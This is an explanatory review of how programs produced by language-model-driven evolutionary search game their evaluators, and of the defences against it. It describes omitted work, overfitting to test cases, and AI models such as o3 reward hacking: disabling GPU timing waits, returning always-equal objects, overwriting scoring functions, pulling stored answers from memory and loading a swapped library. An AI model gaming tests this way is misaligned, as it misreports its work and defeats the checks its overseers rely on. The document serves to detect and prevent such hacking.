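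Oved and colleagues repeated the three systems tasks with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. All 118 of the best scheduling programs they checked scheduled every transaction, but three Cloudcast programs reported the wrong price. This is weak evidence that Gemini produces the scheduling exploit less often. With GPT-5 mini, 3 of 120 runs contained it, and at that rate 118 runs would contain none about 5 percent of the time. Evolution's advantage on these tasks was larger with Gemini, averaging 30 percent after the audit, so removing exploits doesn't always erase the benefit of searching.

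### Data transfers that cost too little

In the Cloudcast task, a candidate program plans how to send a dataset from one cloud region to several others. The evaluator divides the dataset into partitions, and the program chooses a route for each partition to each destination, possibly through other regions. The cost includes a charge for the data sent over each connection and the rent for the machines during the transfer. The score is 1/(1 + total cost).

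Cheng and colleagues report that some programs cut the cost by 90 percent by leaving out some of the partitions. The published method's plan costs 626, and a 90 percent cut from there would multiply the score by almost ten. Programs that included every partition had no comparable way to improve. With each of three search systems and two language models, the average cost over three runs was between 690 and 955, worse than the published method.

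They blame the omission on letting the model rewrite the whole file, when it was supposed to improve only the function that finds routes. Full rewrites also let a program delete the memory limit on the PRISM task. They advise starting with small edits inside a marked region, which protects any check outside it. This restriction would not have stopped the scheduling exploit, because the model is supposed to change the function that returns the schedule.

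The released Cloudcast evaluator gives a score of 0 unless every partition has a connected route to every destination. IBM's audit still found two best programs that sent nothing, so those runs may have used a different version of the evaluator.

The misstated prices get past this check. For each connection on a route, a plan lists the two regions and a record that contains the price. The evaluator confirms that the connection exists, but the simulator in the *Cloudcast* files takes the price from the plan's record. If the real price is $0.09 per gigabyte and the record gives $0.01, the simulator charges $1 instead of $9 for sending 100 gigabytes. The program delivers all the data, so it passes a coverage check. Rerunning the program produces the same false price, so Oved and colleagues had to compare the plans with the original price list.

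This could happen by accident. A program can sensibly build shared routes by treating a connection as free once the plan uses it, so that later routes prefer it. If the program does this by changing the price in its working copy of the network, and then saves the changed record in the plan, the plan is scored as cheaper than it is.

The misstatement also casts doubt on an earlier result. In their first paper, Oved and colleagues reported that EvoX ranked last of three methods on Cloudcast with one run but first with 40. Its best score, 0.00182, implies a cost of about 550, well below the published method's 626. The later study found that EvoX's best Cloudcast program misstated its price. The two papers appear to use the same runs, so EvoX's first place probably depended on a false price.

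### A server that answers 2 percent of requests

PRISM had the highest rate of failures, and its score did include a term for coverage. The task is to place several language models on shared GPUs so that none runs short of memory for the requests it is processing. ADRS's *scheduler design for multi llm serving systems* defines the pressure on a GPU as

pressure = demand for memory / memory still free

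where demand counts for more if the answers are due sooner. Serving less lowers the pressure in two ways, because it reduces demand and leaves more memory free. Suppose a GPU has 80 gigabytes and each model takes up 20 and adds 2 units of demand. With two models on it, the pressure is 4/40 = 0.1. With one, it is 2/60 = 0.033.

According to Oved and colleagues, the score adds the success rate to the reciprocal of the highest pressure. Good programs score about 26.25. If they serve every request, 1 point comes from the success rate and about 25.25 from the reciprocal. A program that answers only 2 percent of requests loses 0.98 points, which it can recover by raising the reciprocal by less than 4 percent. In the example with two models, removing one triples the reciprocal. The success rate therefore had far too little weight to stop programs from gaining by leaving requests unanswered.

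In 18 percent of runs, the highest-scoring program failed in this way. Without the gate that Oved and colleagues applied when they analysed the logs, each of the three search methods would have returned one of these programs as its overall winner.

### Gates and quality floors

The simplest remedy is a coverage gate, which gives no credit to an incomplete answer. For transaction scheduling, this means adding one check that the schedule has as many entries as the workload has transactions. The load-balancing task needed a similar rule after programs dropped most of the experts. The gate doesn't change the scores of programs that return complete answers, so their ranking relative to each other stays the same.

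The evaluator must use data the candidate can't change. In the scheduling task, it should count the transactions in its own workload. For Cloudcast, it should recalculate the cost from a private copy of the price list. Cloudcast's current evaluator gives the candidate a network object and later checks the plan against the same object, so a price comparison that used it could miss a change the candidate had made.

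A quality floor is a weaker protection because it works only on a measure that gets worse when work is missing. If the floor for scheduling were the human method's makespan of 366, the schedule with three transactions would pass with a makespan of 46. On PRISM, a minimum success rate would exclude the failing programs, but a limit on pressure would let them through.

A lower bound on makespan can catch omissions that nobody anticipated. In the first of the three scheduling workloads, more than 50 transactions write to the same data item. Each write needs its own unit of time, so a complete schedule can't take less than 50 units. The exploit's schedule took 16, so it can't have been complete. Such a bound is often easy to calculate, but it would have missed OpenEvolve's program, whose total makespan of 200 is not obviously impossible. It is best used to flag suspicious results, in addition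 to the coverage gate.

### Penalties that grow with the omission

A gate gives the same score to a program that leaves out one transaction and to one that leaves out 99. Cheng and colleagues prefer graded penalties, which could score the two differently. They also argue that failed programs are worth keeping, citing a transaction-scheduling test in which repairing a program that had failed because of a syntax error improved the final score by a factor of 1.1.

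That example is better evidence for repairing programs than for giving them partial credit. The search system automatically sent the broken program back to the model, and could have done so even if the program had scored 0. A syntax error also differs from an omission, because a program with a syntax error may still contain a good scheduling method, whereas one that schedules a single transaction has nothing worth keeping.

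The comparison of search systems in the same report shows no sign that requiring parent programs to be correct hurts the search. ShinkaEvolve has this requirement and OpenEvolve does not. Over ten tasks and two language models, OpenEvolve had the best average result in nine cases and ShinkaEvolve in eight. This is weak evidence because the systems differ in many other ways, but a severe loss of useful ideas would probably have made ShinkaEvolve's results noticeably worse.

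Google Cloud recommends a penalty of −10,000 for programs that can't run safely, and the penalty can also deter reward hacking. For programs that run but fail some tests, it recommends partial credit. It suggests a score of 0.8 for a program that passes four tests out of five, because returning no score would discard the information that the program was close.

When a score gives partial credit, a program can still score higher by leaving out part of the task. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* warns that when a score subtracts a penalty for broken constraints, the search may reach a higher total by ignoring the constraints. It recommends raising the penalty substantially and telling the model that such solutions are invalid whatever their score.

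A designer could easily set the penalty for missing transactions too low in the scheduling benchmark. A penalty of 20 points per missing transaction would lower the score of OpenEvolve's program from 4,973 to 4,073, below the best complete program at 4,386. The schedule with three transactions would lose 5,940 points but still win with 15,337. The penalty would have to be at least 57 points per transaction to put that schedule below the best complete program. A penalty large enough for a modest omission can be too small for an extreme one because this score rises faster and faster as the makespan shrinks.

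Multiplying the score by the share of work done avoids that problem. The schedule with three transactions then gets 21,277 × 0.01 = 213. OpenEvolve's program gets 4,973 × 0.85 = 4,227, just below the best complete program but far above the human method's 2,724.8. The product is nearly proportional to the number of transactions completed per unit of time. Dropping typical transactions therefore gains little, but dropping the ones that cause the most waiting can still raise the score, so a search could produce programs that leave out the hardest part of the task.

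A benchmark can prevent programs from skipping work by making the penalty much larger than the time saved. In RSI-Bench's *Heuristic Scheduling*, the task is to move 25 containers to the right gates, and lower scores are better. Each turn adds one point, each container sent to the wrong gate adds 10,000, and each container never sent adds 1,000,000. Skipping a container would therefore have to save more than a million turns to improve the score. A plan with two containers missing still scores better than one with three missing, so the score still shows progress during the search.

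The transaction-scheduling score could work in the same way. A complete schedule would keep its present score, which is always positive, and an incomplete one would score minus the number of missing transactions. All incomplete schedules would then rank below all complete ones, and those missing the fewest transactions would rank highest among them. Subtracting a constant from every invalid program's score works for many kinds of failure but not for omissions, because the schedule with three transactions would still be the highest-scoring failure and might be given to the model as an example to build on.

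This refinement is more useful when a complete answer is harder to produce. The scheduling search starts from a program that already schedules everything, so a plain gate does little harm there. On Cloudcast, 38 percent of the independent programs returned an error and no score. With Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, only 1,612 of 8,000 attempts at the Heilbronn problem were valid. If every failure scored the same, a search that started without a working program on a task like that could go a long time without guidance.

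With either remedy, the evaluator should also record how much of the task each candidate completed. Oved and colleagues recommend logging one coverage number per candidate. If every log had included one, they would not have had to rerun any programs. PRISM's logs did, so they could remove its failing programs without running them.

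## Fitting the test cases

A candidate overfits if it gains quality or speed on the instances the evaluator scores but not on other instances of the same problem. A coverage check can't detect this, because the candidate may still complete every part of the task and answer the scored instances correctly.

### Overfitting and specialisation

Programs often get faster by relying on a particular property of their inputs, and much of this is good engineering. It is legitimate specialisation if the published task guarantees that property, and overfitting if the test cases merely happen to have it. For example, a program that sorts people's ages can count how many people have each age, which is quicker than comparing them. This is fine if the task specifies that the inputs are ages, but the same program overfits if the task is to sort any list of numbers and the test lists happen to contain only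 ages.

*KernelBench-Verified* describes a program that GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The standard test draws its numbers between 0 and 1, so the correct output is always identical to the input. The program checks whether the input has the dimensions used in the test and, if so, returns it unchanged. It passed with a 374-fold speed-up. Writing code for fixed dimensions is a normal way to speed up a GPU program, and the benchmark allows it. Relying on the absence of negative numbers is illegitimate because the function's purpose is to replace them.

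A program can pass the same test without doing any computation. Three KernelBench tasks have a correct output of zero for every input, so a program that returns zeros without reading the input is always correct. The tasks themselves are at fault, and *KernelBench-Verified* excludes them.

### How programs fit their tests

The crudest method is to hard-code the answers. The program looks up each scored instance in a table of stored solutions. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) lists hard-coded outputs among the ways a program can get a high score without solving the problem.

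A runtime term makes fitting the test cases more attractive, because looking up an answer is faster than computing it. Program B from the earlier examples reaches a quality of 0.88 in 1 second. With equal weights and the runtime term 1/(1 + t), it scores 0.69. A version that stores B's answers and returns them almost instantly scores 0.94, though the two would tie on a benchmark that scored only quality.

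A program can also branch on input size. If every test list has exactly 1,000 items, the program could use a fast method written for that length and a slow general method for all others. It would give correct answers for every length, but the evaluator would never time the slow method. The ReLU program is worse because its shortcut gives wrong answers when the input contains a negative number.

Tuned constants are harder to recognise. Most scheduling and packing programs contain numbers that someone has to choose, such as how long to wait before retrying. A search can adjust these numbers to suit the scored workloads without making the code look suspicious.

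Finally, a program can store an answer during one timing run and return it in later runs. Suppose the baseline takes 1 second on an instance, and the evaluator times the candidate ten times on the same input. The candidate uses the baseline's algorithm, so its true speed-up is 1 and its first run also takes 1 second. It saves the answer and returns it in the other nine runs, which take 0.001 seconds each.

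| How the evaluator combines the ten runs | Apparent speed-up |
|---|---|
| Baseline time divided by the mean runtime | 9.9 |
| Mean of the ten separate speed-ups | 900 |
| Baseline time divided by the median runtime | 1,000 |
| Baseline time divided by the fastest runtime | 1,000 |
| Any of these, after an untimed warm-up on the same input | 1,000 |

Medians and warm-up runs, which protect against timing noise and compilation delays, make this error larger. The harmonic mean limits the effect of one exploited instance among many, but it doesn't help against a program that stores answers, because that program gains on every instance.

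Old answers can also stay in memory without the program saving them. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) reports a GPU program with a recorded speed-up of 283 times that wrote only 0.3 percent of its output. Such a program can pass if its output memory still holds the correct result of an earlier run. The skipped work roughly accounts for the speed-up, since writing 0.3 percent of the output should take about 1/333 of the time. The median verified speed-up for the strongest model in the same study was 1.235 times.

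Storing results within a single run is legitimate. The transaction scheduler that OpenEvolve produced for Cheng and colleagues stores the result for each order it has tried, which helps a user with a new workload as much as it helps the evaluator. Storing answers between runs can also be legitimate if the task specifies that the same inputs will recur.

### Bin packing on unfamiliar instances

FunSearch also evolved rules for online bin packing, where items arrive one at a time and the program must put each in a bin without knowing what comes next. The rules beat the standard hand-designed ones on new instances, but the item sizes in those instances came from the same distribution as in the training instances. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) tested five evolved rules and five hand-designed ones on 6,064 instances from 12 collections, and ranked them by how many bins each used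 beyond a theoretical minimum.

| Rule | Rank out of 10 | Results by collection |
|---|---|---|
| Best-Fit (hand-designed) | 1 | Best or joint best on all but two |
| FS1 (FunSearch) | 2 | Close to Best-Fit on most, never the sole winner |
| EoC (from a similar system, Evolution of Heuristics) | 4 | Best on one whose item sizes resemble its training data |
| FS2 (FunSearch) | 8 | Sole winner on one |
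| FSW (FunSearch) | 10 | Worst on all 12 |

FS1 has twenty constants to tune, while Best-Fit, which puts each item in the fullest bin that has room for it, has none. FS1 scores a bin by the space that would remain after adding the item, giving 3 points for 3 units, 2 points for 5 and 1 point for 7. All bins that would have more than roughly 20 units left get the same score.

These thresholds make sense only for small bins, and some of the test collections have bins that hold tens of thousands of units or more. In those bins, almost every placement leaves more than 20 units free, so FS1 scores nearly all bins equally. If the software breaks ties by taking the first bin, FS1 turns into First-Fit, another good hand-designed rule. That may be why it ranked second, in which case its evolved constants contributed little to the result.

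*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (2025) describes these results as overfitting, whereas Sim and colleagues mostly call the weaker rules specialists. Both descriptions can be right, since a company whose items always follow FSW's training distribution may find it a useful specialist even though it is overfitted as a general rule for online bin packing. Sim and colleagues left out two collections that match the training data of some of the evolved rules, so their ranking shows how well the rules transfer but gives little information about how they perform on familiar instances. However, FSW was worst even on a collection with the same type of distribution as its training data (Weibull) but different parameters, so its speciality is narrow.

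### Public scores and private tests

The broadest check on evolved programs is in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), which collected 121 runs by four search systems. Ten of the 16 tasks come from AtCoder, a programming-contest site that has public tests for development and private ones for the final ranking. The searches used only the public tests. Pelleriti and colleagues then scored the programs on the private tests and compared each run's best program with its starting program.

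Of 30 combinations of system and problem, 9 improved on the private tests, 9 got worse on them despite a better public score, and 12 didn't change. The study's text says that two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30 percent of their problems, but its counts (3 of 8, 1 of 7, 3 of 9 and 2 of 6) show that three did.

Counting losses this way overstates the problem, because even a one-point drop in rating counts as overfitting. Six of the nine losses were 200 points or less, and most of those were tiny, but the other three were serious. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests while OpenEvolve gained 1,606, although both had improved their public scores. On another, OpenEvolve lost 1,995. The user could not have detected any of these losses from the public score.

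Pelleriti and colleagues also classified the models' code changes and found that adjusting numbers was the most common type. In one run, the search set a cooling rate to 0.99992, replaced it with 0.99988, restored the first value a few iterations later, and then repeated the cycle. To see how much of the progress came from such adjustments, the researchers took programs from the middle of a run and tuned only their constants, using a standard optimiser and 24 evaluations. This matched or beat the run's final score for 13 of 15 programs.

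That result mostly concerns mathematical tasks, where tuning to the test isn't overfitting. A researcher who wants the best packing of 26 circles in a square only needs to solve that one instance. A scheduler has to handle jobs that nobody has seen yet, so constants tuned to the test jobs may not work as well on new ones. Tuned constants are an obvious possible cause of the losses on the private tests, but the study doesn't establish that they were responsible.

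### Renting machines that can disappear

Cheng and colleagues studied overfitting on the ADRS task of renting interruptible cloud machines. In a blog post, Li, Xia and colleagues (2025) put the discount on these machines at 60 to 90 percent and give the example of a job that needs 40 hours of computing and is due in 60. At each point, the policy can wait, use a cheap machine if one is available, or pay full price for a guaranteed machine. Waiting costs nothing but uses up the 20 spare hours.

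A policy could easily overfit here. If every interruption in the training data lasts less than an hour, a policy that always waits for a cheap machine looks excellent, but it misses the deadline in a region where one interruption lasts a day. The best policy that Cheng and colleagues report records how long cheap machines have lasted during the current job and sets its thresholds from that record instead of using fixed waiting times. This should help it adapt to unfamiliar regions.

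Cheng and colleagues claim that a single pattern of availability led to worse policies and more varied patterns led to better ones. This is plausible, but the experiment they cite doesn't support it. The experiment used 30 percent of the data for training and the rest for testing, and compared a search that used 3 percent of the training data with one that used all of it. The researchers give no figures for the difference, but say that the cost-saving curves have similar shapes and that the evolved policy and two hand-written ones stay in the same order. If anything, this suggests that a small sample was enough. But a small sample can still contain several patterns, so the experiment may not have tested the claim.

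Another experiment on the same task varied how much the model learned about each candidate's results.

| Feedback to the model | Cost reduction |
|---|---|
| Minimal: total cost only | 7.7% |
| Moderate: the five worst scenarios | 13.0% |
| Detailed: several measures for every trace | 10.2% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that too much detail can lead to overfitting. Detailed feedback does give a model more to fit, since the model can add a special rule for each trace (a record of when cheap machines were available). But to show overfitting, they would need two scores for each level of detail, one on the traces used in the search and one on other traces. If detailed feedback scored higher than less detailed feedback on the first set and lower on the second, overfitting would be the likely cause. With only one score per level, it is equally possible that the long reports distracted the model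 from the important failures.

The gap of 2.8 percentage points between moderate and detailed feedback may also be due to chance. In the paper's main comparison, repeated runs of the same system on this task had standard deviations of 0.5 to 5 percent of the cost. The 5.3-point advantage of moderate over minimal feedback is more convincing.

### Fresh inputs

The direct way to stop a program from reusing stored answers is to give it a new input for every timed run, as HPCAgent-Bench does. In the example above, each of the ten runs would then take 1 second and the speed-up would be 1. The inputs should differ in their values as well as their order, and the baseline should run on the same inputs because some are harder than others. Starting a new process for each run clears the program's memory, but it adds start-up time and doesn't delete any files the program has written.

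An evaluator can use a new input for each timed run and still follow Google Cloud's advice to fix the random seeds, the numbers used to generate test data, so that a candidate always gets the same score. It can use a fixed list of ten seeds, one for each timed run, and the same list for every candidate. No input then repeats within a candidate's runs, and the comparison between candidates stays fair. The final measurement should use seeds that were not used in the search.

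Google Cloud also recommends running a program twice on the same input to check that the outputs match. This catches programs whose output depends on chance, but a program with a stored answer passes. Recording the run times can make the check more useful. If, after a warm-up, a repeated input takes a thousandth of the time of a new one, the program has probably stored something. Google Cloud also treats finishing within microseconds as a sign of a hard-coded answer.

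Fresh inputs must also vary in the property that a program exploits. *KernelBench-Verified* repeats each correctness test with the numbers multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. Only multiplying by −1 catches the ReLU program, since the other two leave all the numbers positive. A different program could still pass all four versions of the ReLU test, because the numbers within each version all have the same sign. It could check the sign of one number and return either the unchanged input or all zeros, which would be wrong for any list that mixed positive and negative numbers.

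The extra tests affected 11.6 percent of problems. On the simplest tasks, they lowered GPT-5.5's average speed-up against the original baseline from 1.37 to 1.17. On tasks that combine several operations, the tests made little difference, and most of the fall in the model's score came from the faster baseline.

### Held-out instances

Testing a program on fresh inputs from the same generator can't show whether it depends on patterns specific to that generator. Oved and colleagues re-evaluated each run's best transaction-scheduling program because it could have scored well on a lucky random draw of the workload. Re-evaluation removes the effect of luck but doesn't test other kinds of workload. It also didn't rule out the program that scheduled a single transaction, because that exploit works on every draw.

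*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends designing and tuning a method on one set of workloads and reporting results on another. For cloud machines, the second set could contain regions the search never used. If it contains only other weeks from the same regions, it can't show whether the policy works in other regions.

Cheng and colleagues sampled 30 percent of the traces for their search on interruptible machines and reported the final result on the full set. Sampling shortens each evaluation and keeps most of the traces out of the search, but the full set still includes the sampled ones. If a policy saves 10 percent on the traces it was tuned on and 4 percent on the rest, its average over the full set is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8 percent, but a new user should expect 4 percent. Reporting the result on the unused 70 percent separately would correct this without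 further evaluation.

A held-out set also becomes less reliable the more it is used to choose between programs, because picking the best of many scores favours lucky ones, as it does with timings. If the limited choice of instances gives each score an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the highest-scoring of 20 equally good programs will look about 3.7 points better than it is. Running the programs again on the same instances doesn't help, since the error comes from the choice of instances. Oved and colleagues cite this effect, known as the optimizer's curse, as one reason the best score rises with the number of runs.

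The usual solution is to divide the instances into three sets. The search uses the first set, and the researcher uses the second to choose among the finished programs and the third only to measure the chosen program. If the researcher changes the program after a disappointing result on the third set, that set has become part of the selection, and the next version has to be measured on a new set. Public benchmarks have this problem on a larger scale, because many research groups choose their methods by the same published test.

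### Penalties on program length

Cheng and colleagues also suggest subtracting points for each line of code to discourage hard-coded solutions, though they didn't test this. A table of answers grows with the number of instances, while a general method stays the same length. But a program can easily evade a per-line penalty by putting a long table on one line, so counting characters would work better.

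Their best evidence is a task that involves repairing faulty network measurements. They say OpenEvolve's 174-line program generalised better than GEPA's 868-line program. Their published averages imply that the 868-line program came from GPT-5. With that model, OpenEvolve averaged 0.930 and GEPA 0.916, a difference well within the variation between runs. With Gemini, GEPA's program had only about 400 lines, yet its average score was lower, at 0.850, against 0.954 for OpenEvolve. Length therefore doesn't explain the difference in scores.

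Other examples weaken the case for a length penalty. FS1, a long list of conditions, was the best of the evolved bin-packing rules, while the much shorter FSW was the worst. The ReLU program needs little more than one check and one return statement. In the AtCoder runs, the best programs stayed about as long as the ones they started from, including those that did worse on the private tests. A length penalty can discourage tables of answers, but it has no effect on tuning, because replacing one constant with another adds no code.

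## Exploiting the evaluator, and how it is detected

Some programs go beyond fitting their test cases and interfere with the scoring. If the evaluator loads a candidate program into its own Python process, the candidate can read the evaluator's data and replace its functions while the process runs. It can then corrupt the timer, the correctness check, the reference answer used by that check, or a constraint on the solution.

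### What the exploits corrupt

On a GPU, a program can shorten its measured runtime by replacing the function that makes the evaluator wait for the work to finish. If the replacement returns immediately, the timer records only the time taken to hand the work to the GPU. If the work takes 50 milliseconds and the handover takes 0.02, a program no faster than the baseline gets a speed-up of 2,500. METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, describes a program by OpenAI's o3 that disabled the wait in this way in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, lists a variant in which the program works in one GPU queue while the evaluator times another.

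The usual correctness check tests whether the candidate's output equals the reference output. On another METR task, o3 returned an object whose own definition of equality made it equal to anything. The object had the right dimensions, took up almost no memory and needed no computation. On a set of programming-contest problems, o3 replaced the evaluator's scoring function with one that always reported success. A candidate can also skip a check. On a task about improving teams of AI agents, Cheng and colleagues found programs that bypassed a stage of the evaluation and so scored well without doing the full task.

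Many evaluators compute the correct answer before they run the candidate, which leaves that answer in memory. The o3 program that disabled the wait also searched the chain of functions that had called it, found the stored answer and returned it, so it appeared to produce correct results in almost no time. A METR task on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, has a similar weakness. A program must make the training faster while ending with nearly the same model weights. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* explains that the program can copy the baseline's weights and skip the training. Testing on held-out instances exposes hard-coded answers, but it doesn't expose a program that finds its answer in the evaluator, because that answer is right on every instance.

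A candidate can also work out the reference answer from a known random seed. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) describes a program that recognised the seeds used in the tests and looked up its answers in a table. Another regenerated the hidden text it was supposed to decode, which it could do because the grader always produced that text from the same seed. Google Cloud recommends fixed seeds so that scores are repeatable, but that advice is sound only if candidates can't find out the seeds.

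The clearest case of a corrupted constraint comes from PRISM, the model-placement task. OpenEvolve let the AI model rewrite the whole file, and one rewrite deleted the variable that held the GPU's memory limit. Comparing a placement with the limit then raised an error, but the program caught it and carried on. The program therefore no longer enforced the limit and could have put 100 gigabytes of models on an 80-gigabyte GPU. An evaluator can prevent this by checking memory use against its own copy of the limit.

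### Sakana AI's GPU programs

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, found one of these exploits only after publishing its results. In February 2025 it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary search for faster GPU programs, and claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over ordinary PyTorch, which outsiders could not reproduce. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company admitted its search had exploited how the evaluation code used memory, which let some programs escape the correctness check.

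A candidate program that does nothing can pass if the evaluator reads its output from memory where the reference program left the correct answer. Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab describes an exploit that matches this description. Filling the output memory with meaningless values before each run would prevent it and add only a little untimed work.

The revised paper *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that its system achieved an average speed-up of 3.13 on 200 KernelBench tasks. Excluding tasks with known flaws lowered the average to 1.49, which reduced the gain over 1 (no speed-up) by more than three-quarters. Some programs on the flawed tasks had false speed-ups of 50 to 120. If the average is an arithmetic mean, one false speed-up of 100 among 200 tasks raises it by about 0.5, so three or four of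 them would explain the whole difference.

The 1.49 figure doesn't isolate the effect of cheating, though, because some of the excluded tasks had inefficient baselines. Beating a poor baseline isn't cheating, even if the speed-up is uninformative.

Sakana's archive of about 30,000 programs is still public. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used it for a comparison on 59 tasks. For each task, reviewers first checked the fastest program that the archive listed as correct. If it gamed the benchmark or merely called PyTorch's own routines, they rejected it and moved on to the next fastest. This takes much less work than reviewing the whole archive, because only programs near the top can affect the comparison.

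### How often models do it

METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it was more than 43 times as common, which implies about 30 percent of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually reward hacked in every run.

These counts depend on the detection method. METR used a language model to flag suspicious runs and also inspected runs with abnormally high scores. On the same runs of an older model, both methods found two real cases, the language model alone found two more, and the score check alone found one more. If the methods' misses were independent, the most likely total would be 3 × 4/2 = 6, one more than the five found. The true number is probably higher, since both methods can miss a subtle hack with an ordinary score.

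The problem has continued with later models. METR (2026) reports that it detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR's estimate of the model's abilities depended heavily on how it treated the runs with detected cheating. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR concluded in an August investigation that they apparently did so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

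The most relevant figures for runtime benchmarks come from GSO, in which a model has to speed up an existing codebase. A solution counts if it passes the correctness tests and reaches at least 95 percent of a human expert's speed-up. Shetty and Jain (2025) reviewed the models' solutions in *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*. They gave GPT-5 the tests, the expert's change, the model's change and a list of criteria, asked several times whether the change was a hack, and took the majority verdict. It classed 30 percent of attempts as hacks, and 18 percent of attempts were hacks that also passed the tests. (The post's summary gives 30 percent as the maximum for any model, while its main text gives it as the average.)

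In the most elaborate case, o3 added a file that Python runs automatically at start-up. The file removed the codebase under test from Python's search path and loaded another copy of the same library, so the benchmark timed the wrong copy. o3 had inserted its own fast functions into that copy. Most of the other published cases are closer to overfitting or partial solutions. For example, some code checked whether a list of row numbers was consecutive, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed it to check only the first, middle and last entries. The new check accepts the list 0, 1, 2, 7, 4, so the code returns the wrong rows.

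The GSO figure includes such cases, so it isn't comparable with METR's. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) shows how much the definition matters. Its coding agents worked on 154 hard programming-contest problems in a folder that also held the test cases and the testing program. The table compares rates from the three studies.

| Models and tasks | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| o3 on HCAST | Cheating, confirmed by hand | 0.7% of runs |
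| GPT-5 on HCAST and RE-Bench | Cheating | 2.3% of runs |
| Claude Sonnet 4 on contest problems | Hard-coded answers or tampering | 4.5% of runs |
| Claude Sonnet 4 on contest problems | Also shortcuts that solve only some inputs | 25.3% of runs |
| Several models on GSO | Tampering, overfitting, stored answers or deleted features | 30% of attempts |
| Several models on GSO | Hacks that pass the tests and reach the expert's speed | 1–5% of attempts |

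In the last row, requiring 95 percent of the expert's speed-up removed most of the hacks because most of them were crude and not very fast. This simple defence would not stop a program that stops the timer early, which can meet any speed requirement. An evolutionary search would select that kind of program. GSO's rates also describe models from 2025. Stanford AIMS Lab lists a pass rate of 44 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, the highest in its table, but gives no hack rate. The GSO leaderboard now shows a second score that penalises detected hacks. In the first adjusted ranking, o3 fell from second place to sixth.

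### Limiting what the model can change and see

Cheng and colleagues advise restricting edits to a marked region because, in their experience, full rewrites made reward hacking more frequent and harder to spot, though they give no counts. But the restriction makes it harder for the search to find programs with a different structure, so they suggest allowing full rewrites once a search needs more variety.

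Edit restrictions protect the evaluator's source code but not the running evaluator. The o3 GPU programs could replace functions and search memory without changing the evaluator's file. To prevent this, the evaluator can run the candidate in a separate process, send it only the input, and accept only plain numbers back. The evaluator then does the timing and the comparison where the candidate can't reach them, and an object that compares equal to everything can't be returned. The extra copying takes time, so the baseline should run in the same way.

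Google Cloud also advises keeping the scoring code in a separate file that the model can't see. METR's results support this, since o3 cheated far more often on RE-Bench, where it could read the whole scoring function. But METR notes that RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and that it used different software to run the model on them.

A comparison by Ishibashi and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They had GPT-5.2-codex write programs that pack 26 circles into a square, scored by the circles' total radius. When they used OpenEvolve, which only prompts the model for code, no program scored above 2.55 in about 1,500 attempts per run. When they ran the same model as an agent in their own system, Vesper, in a folder that contained the evaluation code, it produced scores above 10 billion. However, the agent could also test and debug its work, which made it better at finding both legitimate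 solutions and exploits.

Rajan made a more direct comparison by asking Claude Sonnet 5.5 to attack two sets of command-line tasks, first without seeing the tests and then after reading them. The model found no exploits without the tests and found them on 3 of 129 tasks after reading the tests. The difference is small in absolute terms because these graders were already hard to exploit.

Keeping answers hidden takes care. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training AI agents by trial and error, found a public set of coding tasks whose version history contained the correct solutions. Another set kept reference programs on a branch in the agent's workspace, and a third returned the names of hidden tests as feedback. The team had audited its tasks beforehand but still made 305 more fixes across 114 code repositories during training.

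Telling the model not to cheat is easier but seems to achieve little. METR added such instructions to a task that o3 often hacked and ran each version 20 times. Asking o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and most runs still contained a plan to hack. o3 could recognize that its plans were unwelcome, since it answered "no" all ten times when METR asked whether one of them followed the user's intention.

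Faulty tests make cheating more likely. In nine of EvilGenie's problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. OpenAI's coding agent hard-coded answers on 44 percent of these, compared with 0.7 percent of the others. A program that solves the problem legitimately can pass such a test only by luck, so correcting the tests removes both an unfair penalty and a reason to cheat.

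### Static checks and repeated runs

A static check examines a candidate's code without running it. Google Cloud recommends rejecting any program that uses certain Python features, including the modules sys, os and inspect and the functions eval, exec, getattr and setattr. It also recommends checking that the code outside the marked part is unchanged. Both checks take a fraction of a second and need no language model.

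The list of forbidden features catches only some of the documented exploits. It catches the start-up file that o3 added on GSO, because that file uses sys. It would probably also catch the search for the stored answer, because a Python program normally needs sys or inspect to examine the functions that called it. But a program can redefine equality with an ordinary class, or replace the GPU's waiting function with an ordinary assignment, without using any forbidden feature.

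The list also rejects legitimate programs, such as the many parallel programs that use os to find out how many processor cores they have. Another example is a GSO task about Pydantic, a library for checking data, which was slow because it examined every calling function each time it created a certain kind of object. The developers' fix uses sys to look up only the function it needs, so Google's list would reject it. The list would accept a Gemini model's change that deleted the whole step and broke a feature the tests didn't cover, provided the rest of the code used nothing on the list. The list suits a search for a small mathematical function better than a search for faster system software.

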